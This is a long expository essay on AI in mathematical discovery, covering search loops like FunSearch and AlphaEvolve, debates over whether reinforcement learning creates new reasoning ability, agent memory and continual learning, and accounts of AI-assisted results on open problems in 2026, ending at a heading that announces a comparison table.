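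Attempts by the same model tend to resemble each other, which makes repetition less useful. If the 1,000 attempts are 100 ideas, each worded in ten ways, the chance of at least one success is back down to 18%. Success rates can also differ greatly between problems. Suppose the model succeeds 2% of the time on one problem in ten and never on the other nine. Its average success rate is still 0.002, but the chance of solving a randomly chosen problem in 1,000 attempts is only about 10%, and a million attempts would not raise it.

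Checkers make mistakes too. A checker that wrongly rejects half of the correct ideas lowers the chance of finding a correct one in 1,000 attempts from 86% to 63%, but doubling the number of attempts restores the original chance. Wrong approvals are worse because more attempts don't reduce the proportion of wrong ideas among those accepted. If the checker accepts 1% of the wrong ideas, it approves about five of them for every correct one. The problem gets worse if the system keeps revising its highest-scoring answers, because an answer that exploits an error in the scoring may score higher than all the correct ones.

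### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch was an early system that found new mathematics through this kind of repetition. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The problem is to find the largest cap set in a grid where every point has n coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of points with no three in a line, counting lines that wrap around the edges. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions there are around 3^1600 possibilities, or about 10^763, but checking any one of them is quick.

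FunSearch works as follows.

1. A person writes a scoring program and a skeleton. The skeleton builds a set one point at a time, always adding the point with the highest priority that doesn't complete a line. The model has to write only the rule that assigns priorities, which starts out giving every point the same value.
2. The system picks two earlier rules from its database, favouring short ones with high scores, and puts them in a prompt in order of score. The model writes the next version.
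3. The system runs the new rule and measures the size of the resulting set. It throws away rules that crash, take too long or produce invalid output.
4. It adds the remaining rules to the database and goes back to the second step.

The database is divided into "islands" whose rules evolve independently. From time to time the system wipes the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a top rule from a surviving island. This keeps the attempts varied.

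In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. It used about a million samples from a language model that nobody had trained for the problem. A million random guesses among 10^763 possibilities would almost certainly have failed, so both the model and the people who wrote the skeleton contributed something. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also found that the results did not depend much on which language model they used. Because the output was a short, readable program rather than a list of points, they could see that its rule compared each coordinate with the matching one counted from the other end. They used this to write out the 512-point set by hand.

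AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025), from the same company, runs a similar loop on a larger scale. It can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines, whereas FunSearch evolved a single function of ten to twenty lines. The user marks which parts of a program may change and supplies the scoring code. The system picks one program to improve and several others as inspiration, and gives them to the models with their scores. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, proposes many edits, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro proposes fewer but better ones. The system runs easy tests on each new program first, and runs harder ones only if it passes. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples rather than millions, and can use up to about 100 hours of computing to test a single program.

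AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. AlphaEvolve found it by evolving a program that searches for such methods, and Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the necessary changes took 15 rounds of mutation.

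The computer scientist Ernest Davis was less impressed. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) points out that the method uses complex multiplications even when the matrices contain only real numbers. Each complex multiplication takes three real ones, so the method needs between 50 and 144 real multiplications, which is worse than Strassen's 49. Davis also wanted to know more about the failures. DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%, but DeepMind published the statements of only the problems where it beat the best known answer. DeepMind also didn't disclose how much human effort or how many different settings each success needed.

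Later work partly answers the question about effort. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), specialists spent many months adjusting their goals and scoring rules before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions. This is expected, since a search that optimises a score will find any invalid solutions that the scoring rules allow. Other groups can reproduce some of the results, though. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

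### Agents that choose their own steps

In both FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a fixed program controls the sequence of steps and calls the language model only to write code. In many agent systems of 2026, the model makes more of the decisions. *KARL* (2026), for example, describes an agent that answers questions by searching large collections of documents. Its developers used reinforcement learning to train it to choose what to look up and when to condense what it has read. It can take up to 200 steps on one question.

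Newer systems also try to cope with checks that are slow, noisy and expensive. Novikov and colleagues accept that AlphaEvolve can't handle problems that need experiments by hand, which rules out much of chemistry and biology. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, tackle this by adding a second, statistical model that learns from every experiment so far. For each design the LLM proposes, the statistical model predicts a score and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. If it predicts 7 ± 0.5 for one molecule and 6 ± 3 for another, testing the second may be the better use of money, because it could turn out much better and the system will learn more from the result. After each test, the system updates the statistical model and the LLM proposes again.

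Yu and colleagues compared their system with an LLM that only reflected on its past results. In antibody design, their system reached an average binding energy 18.2% lower after 200 evaluations, where lower is better. In a task that required molecules to meet several goals at once, it scored 62.4% higher than the LLM alone and 63.1% higher than a standard statistical search. So the LLM and the statistical model each seem to supply something the other lacks. Somebody still has to specify what to measure, and Yu and colleagues say their approach doesn't cover discoveries for which nobody can yet do that.

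### Newly able, or only more reliable

FunSearch never changed its language model, so the model was no better at writing rules after a million attempts than before the first. Reinforcement learning does change the model, using the same kind of check. Researchers disagree about whether this creates new abilities or only makes the model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do.

Most of the evidence comes from a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. To estimate it, researchers have the model make n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones and compute

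pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. With ten attempts, two of them correct, there are 120 possible groups of three, and 56 contain no correct answer, so pass@3 is about 53%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the formula for independent attempts would give 49%, and that shortcut is too low on average. The final figure is an average over all the problems in a test.

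Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k for a large k measures how many problems a model can solve at all. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, on a test with two problems, a model might solve one 10% of the time and the other 1% of the time before reinforcement learning. If it afterwards solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second, its pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 30%, but its pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%.

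Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models, some of which had training beyond pretraining, with the same models after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models with reinforcement learning did better when k was small, but the base models usually overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the scores of a Qwen model with seven billion parameters changed as follows:

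| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, a 30-question competition for American school students, the base model solved 23 problems at least once and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's answers to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a test of school arithmetic, and found at least one answer with sound reasoning for 24 of them. On an easier set of mathematics problems, however, the trained model was still slightly ahead at 256 attempts, solving 97.2% of the problems against the base model's 96.2%.

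### Why hard problems teach nothing

The arithmetic of training explains part of this. In GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times. Each attempt then gets a score relative to the others,

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards,

with a tiny number added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Say that one of eight attempts is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The correct attempt has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4, so training makes the correct one more likely. But if all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the problems a model most needs to learn from are therefore the ones that teach it least.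 At a success rate of 0.002, eight attempts all fail about 98% of the time.

Yue and colleagues suggest a related reason. A program can learn Go by starting from random moves, but there are so many possible texts that a language model has to start from what it learned in pretraining. Most texts that are very different from what it learned are nonsense and get no reward, so training pulls the model back towards what it already tends to write.

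If reinforcement learning mostly sharpens a model's existing tendencies, a different way of sampling might give the same benefit without any training. One method is to raise the probability of each whole answer to a power α and rescale. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Karan and Du in which sampling from a base model this way did nearly as well as GRPO on a standard mathematics test. It adds that researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities.

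Several other studies support Yue and colleagues. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compared successes question by question and found that, after reinforcement learning, more questions lost a correct answer than gained one. In *OMEGA* (2025), training improved separate mathematical skills, but accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a new strategy. The latest study, *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), concludes that reinforcement learning "sharpens" and "does not expand". In its experiment, which cost about three dollars, a model with 14 billion parameters gained 2.1 points on pass@1 while its pass@64 fell. But the experiment compared one model with a single trained version of it on one mathematics task, so it can't show that the conclusion holds for reinforcement learning in general.

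### Results on the other side

The best-known opposing result comes from ProRL, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and others on prolonged reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues cite it as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can expand what a model can solve. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two findings by arguing that a model in training first concentrates on answers that already work, which narrows its range, and only later explores enough to widen it. That may be right, but tripling the length of training made pass@256 worse in the table above, so longer training can't be enough on its own.

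The training reward also matters. If each attempt earns a reward separately, the model does best by giving its safest answer every time. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) instead rewards the best answer in a group of attempts, so a model can try different things. As a result, the model's answers stayed more varied and it solved more problems.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that once a model can carry out f and g separately, reinforcement learning can teach it to apply one to the result of the other, and that the model learns a general skill of combining operations. Imitating worked examples did not teach this skill. The advantage over the base model shrank on easy problems and grew on difficult ones, the opposite of what sharpening alone would produce. If this holds up widely, it is encouraging for discovery, since much new mathematics consists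 of known steps in an order nobody had tried.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a less encouraging result. They used a small model and arithmetic problems with code names in place of numbers, so that the model couldn't rely on its earlier training. They trained versions of the model on examples that worked through problems forwards, backwards, or either way at random, then applied reinforcement learning with longer problems. The version trained on both methods learned when to use each, and its accuracy on longer problems rose from 47% to 96%. The version trained only on the forward method barely improved, from 57% to 58%, because half the problems were unsuited to that method and it never learned the other.

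They also tested problems that combine several parts. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts only if the worked examples had included two-part problems. Otherwise the model learned nothing about combining parts, even though it could do each one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' finding. The kind of task may matter, or a model may need to combine parts successfully on occasion before training can build on it. The arithmetic of GRPO points towards the second explanation.

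Cai and colleagues' remedy follows from that arithmetic. They gave a model 256 attempts at every training problem, then picked ten problems it could barely solve and ten just beyond its reach. A teacher model wrote solutions to these twenty, and the student trained on them briefly before ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 had risen by an average of 9.8 points over the base models across five models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning alone had lowered it by 0.5 points. Yue and colleagues had also found that copying a stronger model's reasoning raised the whole pass@k curve. These results show that the limit can move, but at the edge of human knowledge no teacher model has the solutions. The student would have to get them from people, luck or a long search like AlphaEvolve's.

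The results for agents are better. *KARL* trained a model for three rounds on biomedical questions, each time using attempts by the latest version. The model's score rose from 66.0 to 85.0, and the best of two attempts by the final model beat the best of 16 by the original. For a different set of search questions, *KARL* left out of training every question that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts. After training, the model could answer 37% of those questions at least some of the time.

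Sixteen attempts are not many, though. A model with a 2% chance per attempt fails 16 times in a row 72% of the time, so the original model could probably have answered some of those questions with more attempts. Yue and colleagues often saw base models overtake their trained versions only after many more attempts. Still, an agent that looks things up gets information its pretraining did not contain, and Yue and colleagues named this kind of interaction with an environment as a likely way past the limit they had found.

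For discovery, an increase in reliability can have much the same effect as a new ability. As in the example of the 5,000-token proof, a small gain in reliability at each step can make a practically impossible proof achievable, even if no step is new to the model. But training that makes a model more reliable also reduces the variety of its ideas. A discovery may well depend on an odd idea, and if training has removed that idea, no number of attempts will bring it back.

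### Frozen weights

A FunSearch run gets better over time because its database keeps what worked. Most deployed language models have nothing comparable inside them, because developers normally freeze the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) before release. Patel argued in a June 2025 essay that this is a basic obstacle to useful AI. *Dwarkesh's problems with LLMs* (2025), a post on the blog New Savanna, quotes the essay at length.

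Patel spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get LLMs to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten at these tasks. A person who started at that level would improve. Patel thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, and less because of their raw intelligence. An LLM can do some of this within a session. After Patel rewrote a few of its bad paragraphs, it began to make good suggestions, but it lost everything it had learned when the session ended.

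The argument applies to research at least as well as to editing. After a year on a problem, a scientist knows which approaches fail, which instruments give odd readings and which published results not to trust. Much of this never appears in print, so a model can't learn it from pretraining. In January 2026, heise online quoted Hassabis as saying that today's AI has a "goldfish brain". He listed continual learning (learning that continues after release) among the breakthroughs still missing.

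Patel treats this as an engineering gap. He expected it to delay the economic effects of AI by years but thought that solving it would make models suddenly much more valuable. The New Savanna post argues that the problem is more fundamental. An ordinary computer keeps memory separate from processing, so more memory can simply be added. In an LLM the same weights do both, which leaves no obvious place for a new memory. The post concludes that real continual learning will need new architectures on different hardware. But its argument is about memory inside the network, and an external database like FunSearch's is easy to extend. The practical question is whether external memory is good enough, or whether weights can be changed safely.

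### Notes and long contexts

The simplest remedy is for the agent to write down what it learns and reread it later. *RADE* (2026) recommends trying this first because one can correct or delete a bad note without retraining anything. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents can learn continually without regularly changing their weights, provided they also learn to manage their notes. Notes could also remain after the model that wrote them is replaced, and *Learning on the Job* (2026) aims to measure how well one model can use another's notes.

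Notes can also make an agent worse. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) studied agents that kept rewriting their notes as experience came in. In the clearest case, an agent became worse at the problems its notes were about. The models grouped experiences that didn't belong together and turned narrow lessons into general rules. Since each rewrite started from the previous one, small mistakes accumulated. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a rule an agent learned from one type of programming error appears in its instructions for another type, where it may do harm.

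In research, a method might fail only because of a bad setting. If an agent's summary then records that the method doesn't work, that note might steer every later attempt away from the right answer. Keeping the original records beside the summary would help, because the agent could check why it had reached a conclusion. FunSearch had less of this problem because its memory held actual programs with measured scores rather than summaries.

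Another remedy is to keep more of the session in the context window, though too much text hurts performance. In *KARL*, the agent did about equally well with 10 or 20 documents per search, but much worse with 40, which filled most of the window and left too little room for reasoning. Long-running agents therefore compress what they have read into a summary. Patel suspected that this would be brittle outside software engineering, because much experience is hard to put into words.

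*KARL* measures how much compression helps. On difficult search questions, the trained agent scored 0.57 with compression and 0.39 without it. An untrained model that did all its own searching scored 0.44 when it also wrote the summaries and 0.54 when the trained model wrote them. So reinforcement learning can improve how a model decides what to remember. However, these were questions about written documents with checkable answers, which is where one would expect text summaries to work best. The results provide little evidence about the unwritten knowledge that worried Patel.

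### Changing the weights

Developers could instead let the model go on training while people use it. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new damages what the network already knew. One classic defence, which *RADE* mentions, is elastic weight consolidation. It trains on the new material with a penalty for changing weights that mattered before:

total loss = loss on new material + (λ ÷ 2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

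Here θᵢ is the current value of a weight, θᵢ* is its value before the new training, Fᵢ estimates the weight's importance to the old tasks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps important weights close to their old values and lets the others move freely. This slows forgetting but also makes the network less able to learn. It is also difficult to estimate importance for everything a large model can do. *RADE* recommends changing weights only for patterns that have proved stable, and testing that nothing else has broken.

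Notes and weights may work best together. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (November 2026) compares the two and suggests that reinforcement learning can improve how well an agent uses the experience it has kept. Scientists do something somewhat similar when they keep details in a notebook and the judgement about what those details mean in their heads.

The last remedy is to keep the deployed model unchanged and train its successor on what it did. *KARL*'s three rounds are a small example, since each version generated the attempts that the next one learned from. AlphaEvolve has instead helped its successors by speeding up training. It found a better way to split up matrix multiplications, which cut the training time of Gemini, the model it runs on, by 1%.

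Training a model on one kind of question can make it worse at others. After three rounds of training on biomedical questions, the *KARL* model scored lower than the original on a general search test (42.2, down from 44.7) and on questions about company finances (68.3, down from 72.7). Training on biomedical and general search questions together avoided this. The resulting model beat the original on both biomedical and general search questions, and it scored 76.0 on finance, which neither training set covered.

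A successor can therefore learn from earlier experience without losing much, at least when developers choose a good mixture of training data. But this learning has to wait until the next training run, and reinforcement learning can teach only the lessons that somebody has found a way to score. A scientist can learn as much from a failed experiment as from a successful one, but in training that rewards only correct answers, an experiment that fails every time does not change the weights.

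## Open problems that AI has solved

Nearly all of the famous discoveries that AI made in 2026 were in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where results can be proved, and proofs are much easier to score than experiments. Between May and November, AI systems settled several problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. What these results show about language models depends on who picked each problem, how much people helped, how many attempts failed and whether the main idea was new.

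RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), a commentary published before any of these results, offers a useful standard for giving AI credit. It argues that correct results are easy to produce, because anyone can chain a few known facts together, but that results that matter are hard to find. A new conceptual idea would be more convincing if it made people say "I get it now" when they heard it explained, and if they could build on it. The commentary suggests that a model could settle the matter by giving an answer "far beyond the researcher's own capacity to produce" that changes a field. But it expects years of argument instead, because it is hard to work out afterwards how much of a joint result came from the model.

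Besides whether each result is correct, we can ask whether the people involved could have had the idea themselves, whether specialists care about the answer, and whether anyone else can understand the idea well enough to use it.

### Two conjectures that turned out to be false

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős considered how many pairs of points can be exactly one centimetre apart when n points are placed on a flat sheet. A row of points spaced one centimetre apart has n − 1 such pairs, and a carefully chosen square grid has somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than the grid. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Williams describes this as the first time an LLM had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

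*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, considers the result a real conceptual advance because the model introduced some small new abstractions and did not find the answer by brute force. But he adds that the model was still combining ideas from the mathematical literature, whereas Einstein's breakthrough seemed to come from somewhere unrelated.

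The mathematician Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, has a similar view of who deserves the credit. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column about AI and mathematics, quotes him as saying that the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but that nobody has credited the solution itself to a human and nobody should. This seems right, since every mathematician uses other people's theorems, and we don't usually credit a new theorem to the people who proved the ones it relies on.

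The Jacobian conjecture was disproved in July. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this number is the same everywhere and isn't zero, then another polynomial map can undo the first one. A single map that has a nonzero constant determinant but sends two different points to the same place is enough to disprove this. A search for such a map might never succeed, but checking a proposed one takes only routine algebra.

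Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, found a counterexample with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Several independent mathematicians then verified the result. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem, so a person chose a good problem to work on. But the little that Alpöge said about the process, including his thanks to the model for working during the football World Cup final, suggests that the model did most of the searching.

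### Fluids that reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

- u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, and p is its pressure.
- (u · ∇)u describes how the flow carries itself along, which can make differences in speed sharper.
- νΔu is the effect of viscosity, which smooths those differences out.
- f is any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller.
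- ∇ · u = 0 means that the fluid can't be compressed.

A flow "blows up" if it starts out smooth and reaches infinite speed in a finite time. Whether this can happen is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Mathematicians had sometimes used forces that weren't smooth to make fluids behave irregularly, but according to Quanta Magazine, the prize version requires the force to be smooth too.

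On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that blowup can happen under a smooth force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, that is about 100 years of work by a single agent.

The agents followed an approach that Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* credits to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, were also working on the problem. According to Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, the two had spent almost a year on it with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. They then learned that an OpenAI team was taking a similar approach to a related problem.

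Live Science reports that Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing about the unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that the prompts Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

The dispute matters more for attribution than for judging what the model can do, because knowing that a route is promising can save an enormous amount of searching. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI got a valuable hint, but such a hint is still a long way from a complete proof. If OpenAI is right, the approach still came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Either way, people supplied the strategy, and the agents did the very hard work of carrying it out.

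On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blowup with no outside force. Williams notes that this is a stronger result, because a force of zero is also a smooth force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026), Terence Tao describes the proof as heavily AI-assisted and says that it has a computer-checkable version. Buckmaster and Alpöge, with Matei Coiculescu, also proved unforced blowup for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Two experts had been steering AI tools for more than a year, so it is harder to tell which ideas were theirs and which were the AI's, as RAND's commentary predicted.

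### Hundreds of results from thousands of attempts

On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, worked out how many problems the model had attempted. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 important open problems and published work on 372 of them, or about 9%. (Other counts of the release go as high as 706, probably because people count the results differently.)

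| Stage | Approximate number | Share of the 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that the model attempted | 4,000 | 100% |
| Problems with a published result | 372 | 9% |
| Problems that OpenAI says the model fully solved | 234 | 6% |
| Results with a complete proof in Lean | 156 | 4% |

For another 27% of the 372, OpenAI said the model had solved special cases. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. By then, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems, which matters because Lean can certify a valid proof of the wrong statement.

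Leech and colleagues think at least three of the results were good enough for a Fields Medal. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples. Most of the rest proved or disproved a general statement, which usually requires an argument that covers infinitely many cases.

The model also didn't need a huge search for each problem. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that, according to the company, most results came from giving one prompt to one agent. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average result took about three hours of computing and cost between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole project cost between $400,000 and $4 million. That would be roughly $1,000 to $11,000 per published result, which is in the same range as a mathematician's salary for a month or two.

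OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results, which weakens these figures because outsiders can't see whether the other prompts contained a helpful suggestion. Leech and colleagues also point out that the 9% is well below the 45% success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement.

A rate of 9% is still impressive for problems experts had left open. Earlier systems had done less on easier targets. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known answer in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who worked on the project, thought an expert could have obtained any one of those improvements in a few months. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (May 2026) summarised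 a paper in which an agent used Lean to check its ideas as it went and solved nine open problems from Erdős's list.

Some problems that AI was said to have solved had already been solved. In October 2025, TechCrunch reported an OpenAI executive's claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. GPT-5 had actually found existing papers with the solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution.

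The best count of such cases comes from Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They gave Google's Gemini 700 Erdős problems listed as open. It resolved 13, but eight of these already had a solution in the literature, so only five solutions, less than 1% of the 700, seemed to be new. Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without anybody noticing.

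Some of the less famous results among the 372 could have come from obscure earlier publications, but the most famous could not, because hundreds of specialists would have recognised a published solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

### Two results in computer science

Multiplying two n × n matrices by the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. It can't go below 2, because the answer itself has n² numbers, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI settled the exponent. OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4 in October, and outside researchers have since proved independently that it works. On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, with the exponent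 formalised in Lean.

For n = 10,000, the schoolbook method takes n^3, or one trillion, steps, while n^2.37 is about three billion and n^2.25 is one billion. These figures leave out constant factors, which can be large enough to make a method useless in practice, so the value of the result is mainly scientific.

The November proof is especially relevant to the claim that AI only searches. AlphaEvolve found its 4 × 4 method by trial and scoring, but trying out methods cannot show that every possible method needs at least n^2.25 steps. That requires an argument that also covers methods nobody has thought of.

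The other result concerns minimum spanning trees. Suppose an engineer has to connect some towns by cable and knows the price of each possible link. The minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that joins all the towns. Computer scientists already knew a method whose running time is proportional to the number of links, but it depends on random choices. They had looked for decades for an equally fast method that makes no random choices.

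Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such a method on 23 November. They said the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (quoted in Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). They described their own work as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

This may be the clearest attribution of any result of 2026, because authors have good reason to exaggerate their own contribution and these three played theirs down. They also understood the method well enough to simplify it, so the idea passes RAND's test of whether people can grasp it and build on it. People checked the argument by reading it, so a model's suggestion can become a reliable result without a proof assistant.

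### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The sum converges when the real part of the complex number s is greater than 1, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other s except 1. The hypothesis is that every zero with a real part between 0 and 1 has a real part of exactly 1/2.

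The zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. To see how, give each power of a prime p the weight log p, give every other whole number the weight zero, and call the total weight up to X the von Mangoldt sum, ψ(X). It is close to X. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for every X above 74,

|ψ(X) − X| < √X · (log X)² ÷ 8π.

When X is a trillion, the difference must be less than about 30 million, or 0.003% of X. A zero in the wrong place would allow a much bigger difference.

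Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude in August to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the share of zeros that mathematicians can prove to lie on the line the hypothesis predicts from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that this brought a proof of the hypothesis no closer. That is reasonable, since even 99% would leave room for exceptions.

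In October OpenAI's AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in which all of the zeta function's zeros lie to the left of some fixed vertical line. The line's real part must be below 1 but may be well above 1/2. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have worked through the proof, unlike those of other AI results at the time, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

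Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length from the announcement, which explains some of the central idea. It descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler version of the problem, in which one counts the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov's method works roughly like this:

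1. Construct a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and make each of these zeros count m times.
2. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats.
3. If there are N solutions, then N × m can't be greater than D, so N is at most D ÷ m.

A zero of a polynomial counts twice if the derivative is also zero there, three times if the second derivative is zero too, and so on. This doesn't work for whole numbers, because there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

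Alpöge and Claude replaced repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another with a different kind of symmetry. Each lift imitates one repetition of a zero. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting a chain of length √X for a von Mangoldt sum of length X, and says that this would astonish other mathematicians.

Alpöge also reports steering the collaboration with Claude toward combining "two quite different ideas" that worked in a toy version of the problem, and then identifying the real setting that resembled it. From there, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and this happened tens of times. The announcement's timeline runs from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to 16 November, so the last stretch took about six weeks.

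The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, says that versions in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading one at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years.

Within a day, volunteers had checked the code. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they did:

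- They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same proof file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves that exact statement.
- Several separate programs checked every step. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can never accept a false argument, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

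The result is therefore about as certain as mathematics can be, but hardly anyone understands it. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's explanation "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

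The proof looks like what Boden calls combining, on a scale that no person could manage. Stepanov's method and theta lifts are both decades old, and Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But the combination itself seems to be new and important. Williams recalls Tao saying in March that mathematicians value the problem partly because a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. The proof appears to have needed at least such a connection. It will be hard to tell whether it also contains a new type of mathematics until people have fully understood it.

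### How much came from people

The table puts the main cases side by side.

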